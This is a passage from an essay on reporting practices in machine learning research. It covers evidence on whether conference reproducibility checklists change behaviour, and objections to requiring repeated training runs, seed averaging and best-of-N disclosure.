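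The evidence that checklists change behaviour is modest. The higher reporting rates after 2020 are based on submitters' own answers. Magnusson and colleagues also collected reviewers' opinions at two conferences, where 59.9% called the answers somewhat useful, 17.0% very useful and 23.2% not useful. At NeurIPS 2019, which used a similar checklist, 34% of reviewers had called it useful, although they could also say that they had not read it. Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the answers to make submitters more accountable, and EMNLP published them in 2025.

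Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the published answers for 3,214 papers. The questions about experiments had some of the highest "yes" rates. In the main conference papers, 44.9% of the reasons for a "no" were empty or at most ten words long. That is a crude measure of effort, since ten words can be enough to explain that a group could afford only one run. Contradictory answers are clearer evidence of carelessness. In 281 of 1,809 main conference papers, or 15.5%, submitters answered "no" or "not applicable" to a general question and then "yes" to one that depended on it. The abstract gives 6%, which does not match these counts. Only 50 papers did this in the questions about experiments.

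Jinnath and Zhao did not check whether the cited sections contained the claimed information, so their study cannot show how many papers with a "yes" reported the number of runs behind a score. Making the answers public at least allows others to check.

### Objections

No group will repeat a very large pretraining run ten times to estimate a standard deviation. But it can state that it trained only once and limit its conclusion to the model it has. It can also measure the noise on smaller models trained the same way, or estimate it from the last checkpoints of the large run, and then judge whether a single-run gap is large enough to be convincing. These estimates may not carry over to the larger scale. The speech study found a different noise level after only doubling the training data, and two of van der Wal and colleagues' ten runs at their largest size failed in a way that smaller models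 might not have revealed. Claims about methods at this scale therefore usually have to remain tentative.

A second concern is that stricter rules would favour rich laboratories. This is true of rules that require more runs. If every method needs 29 runs, comparing one new method with five baselines takes 174 trainings, and few university groups could do that for a large model. Disclosure rules would instead help smaller groups. Best-of-N reporting already favours whoever can run the most trials, and readers who know N can discount the score. They can also give a small group credit for winning with fewer trials than its rival. But disclosure works only if everyone complies, because an honest mean looks worse than a competitor's unlabelled maximum. Journals and conferences could reasonably demand disclosure from everyone, and repeated runs only when a paper makes a method claim and its models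 need little enough compute to retrain.

Averages over seeds leave out the variation from the data split and the hyperparameter search. Bouthillier and colleagues' results support both this criticism and a remedy, which is to vary the split and as many other sources of variation as the compute budget allows in the same runs. However, scores on new splits are not comparable with published scores on the standard one, so a group that uses new splits has to retrain its baselines instead of copying their scores.

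Finally, a company that deploys one model needs to know how well that model will do on new inputs, and the average of ten runs is of little use to it. Bouthillier and colleagues accept that their test does not apply when somebody buys access to a finished model. The company can sensibly choose the best of ten runs on validation data, but it still needs a test score that played no part in the choice, with a confidence interval computed over the test questions. If the model will need retraining when new data arrives, the spread between runs matters again, because the next run may be worse.
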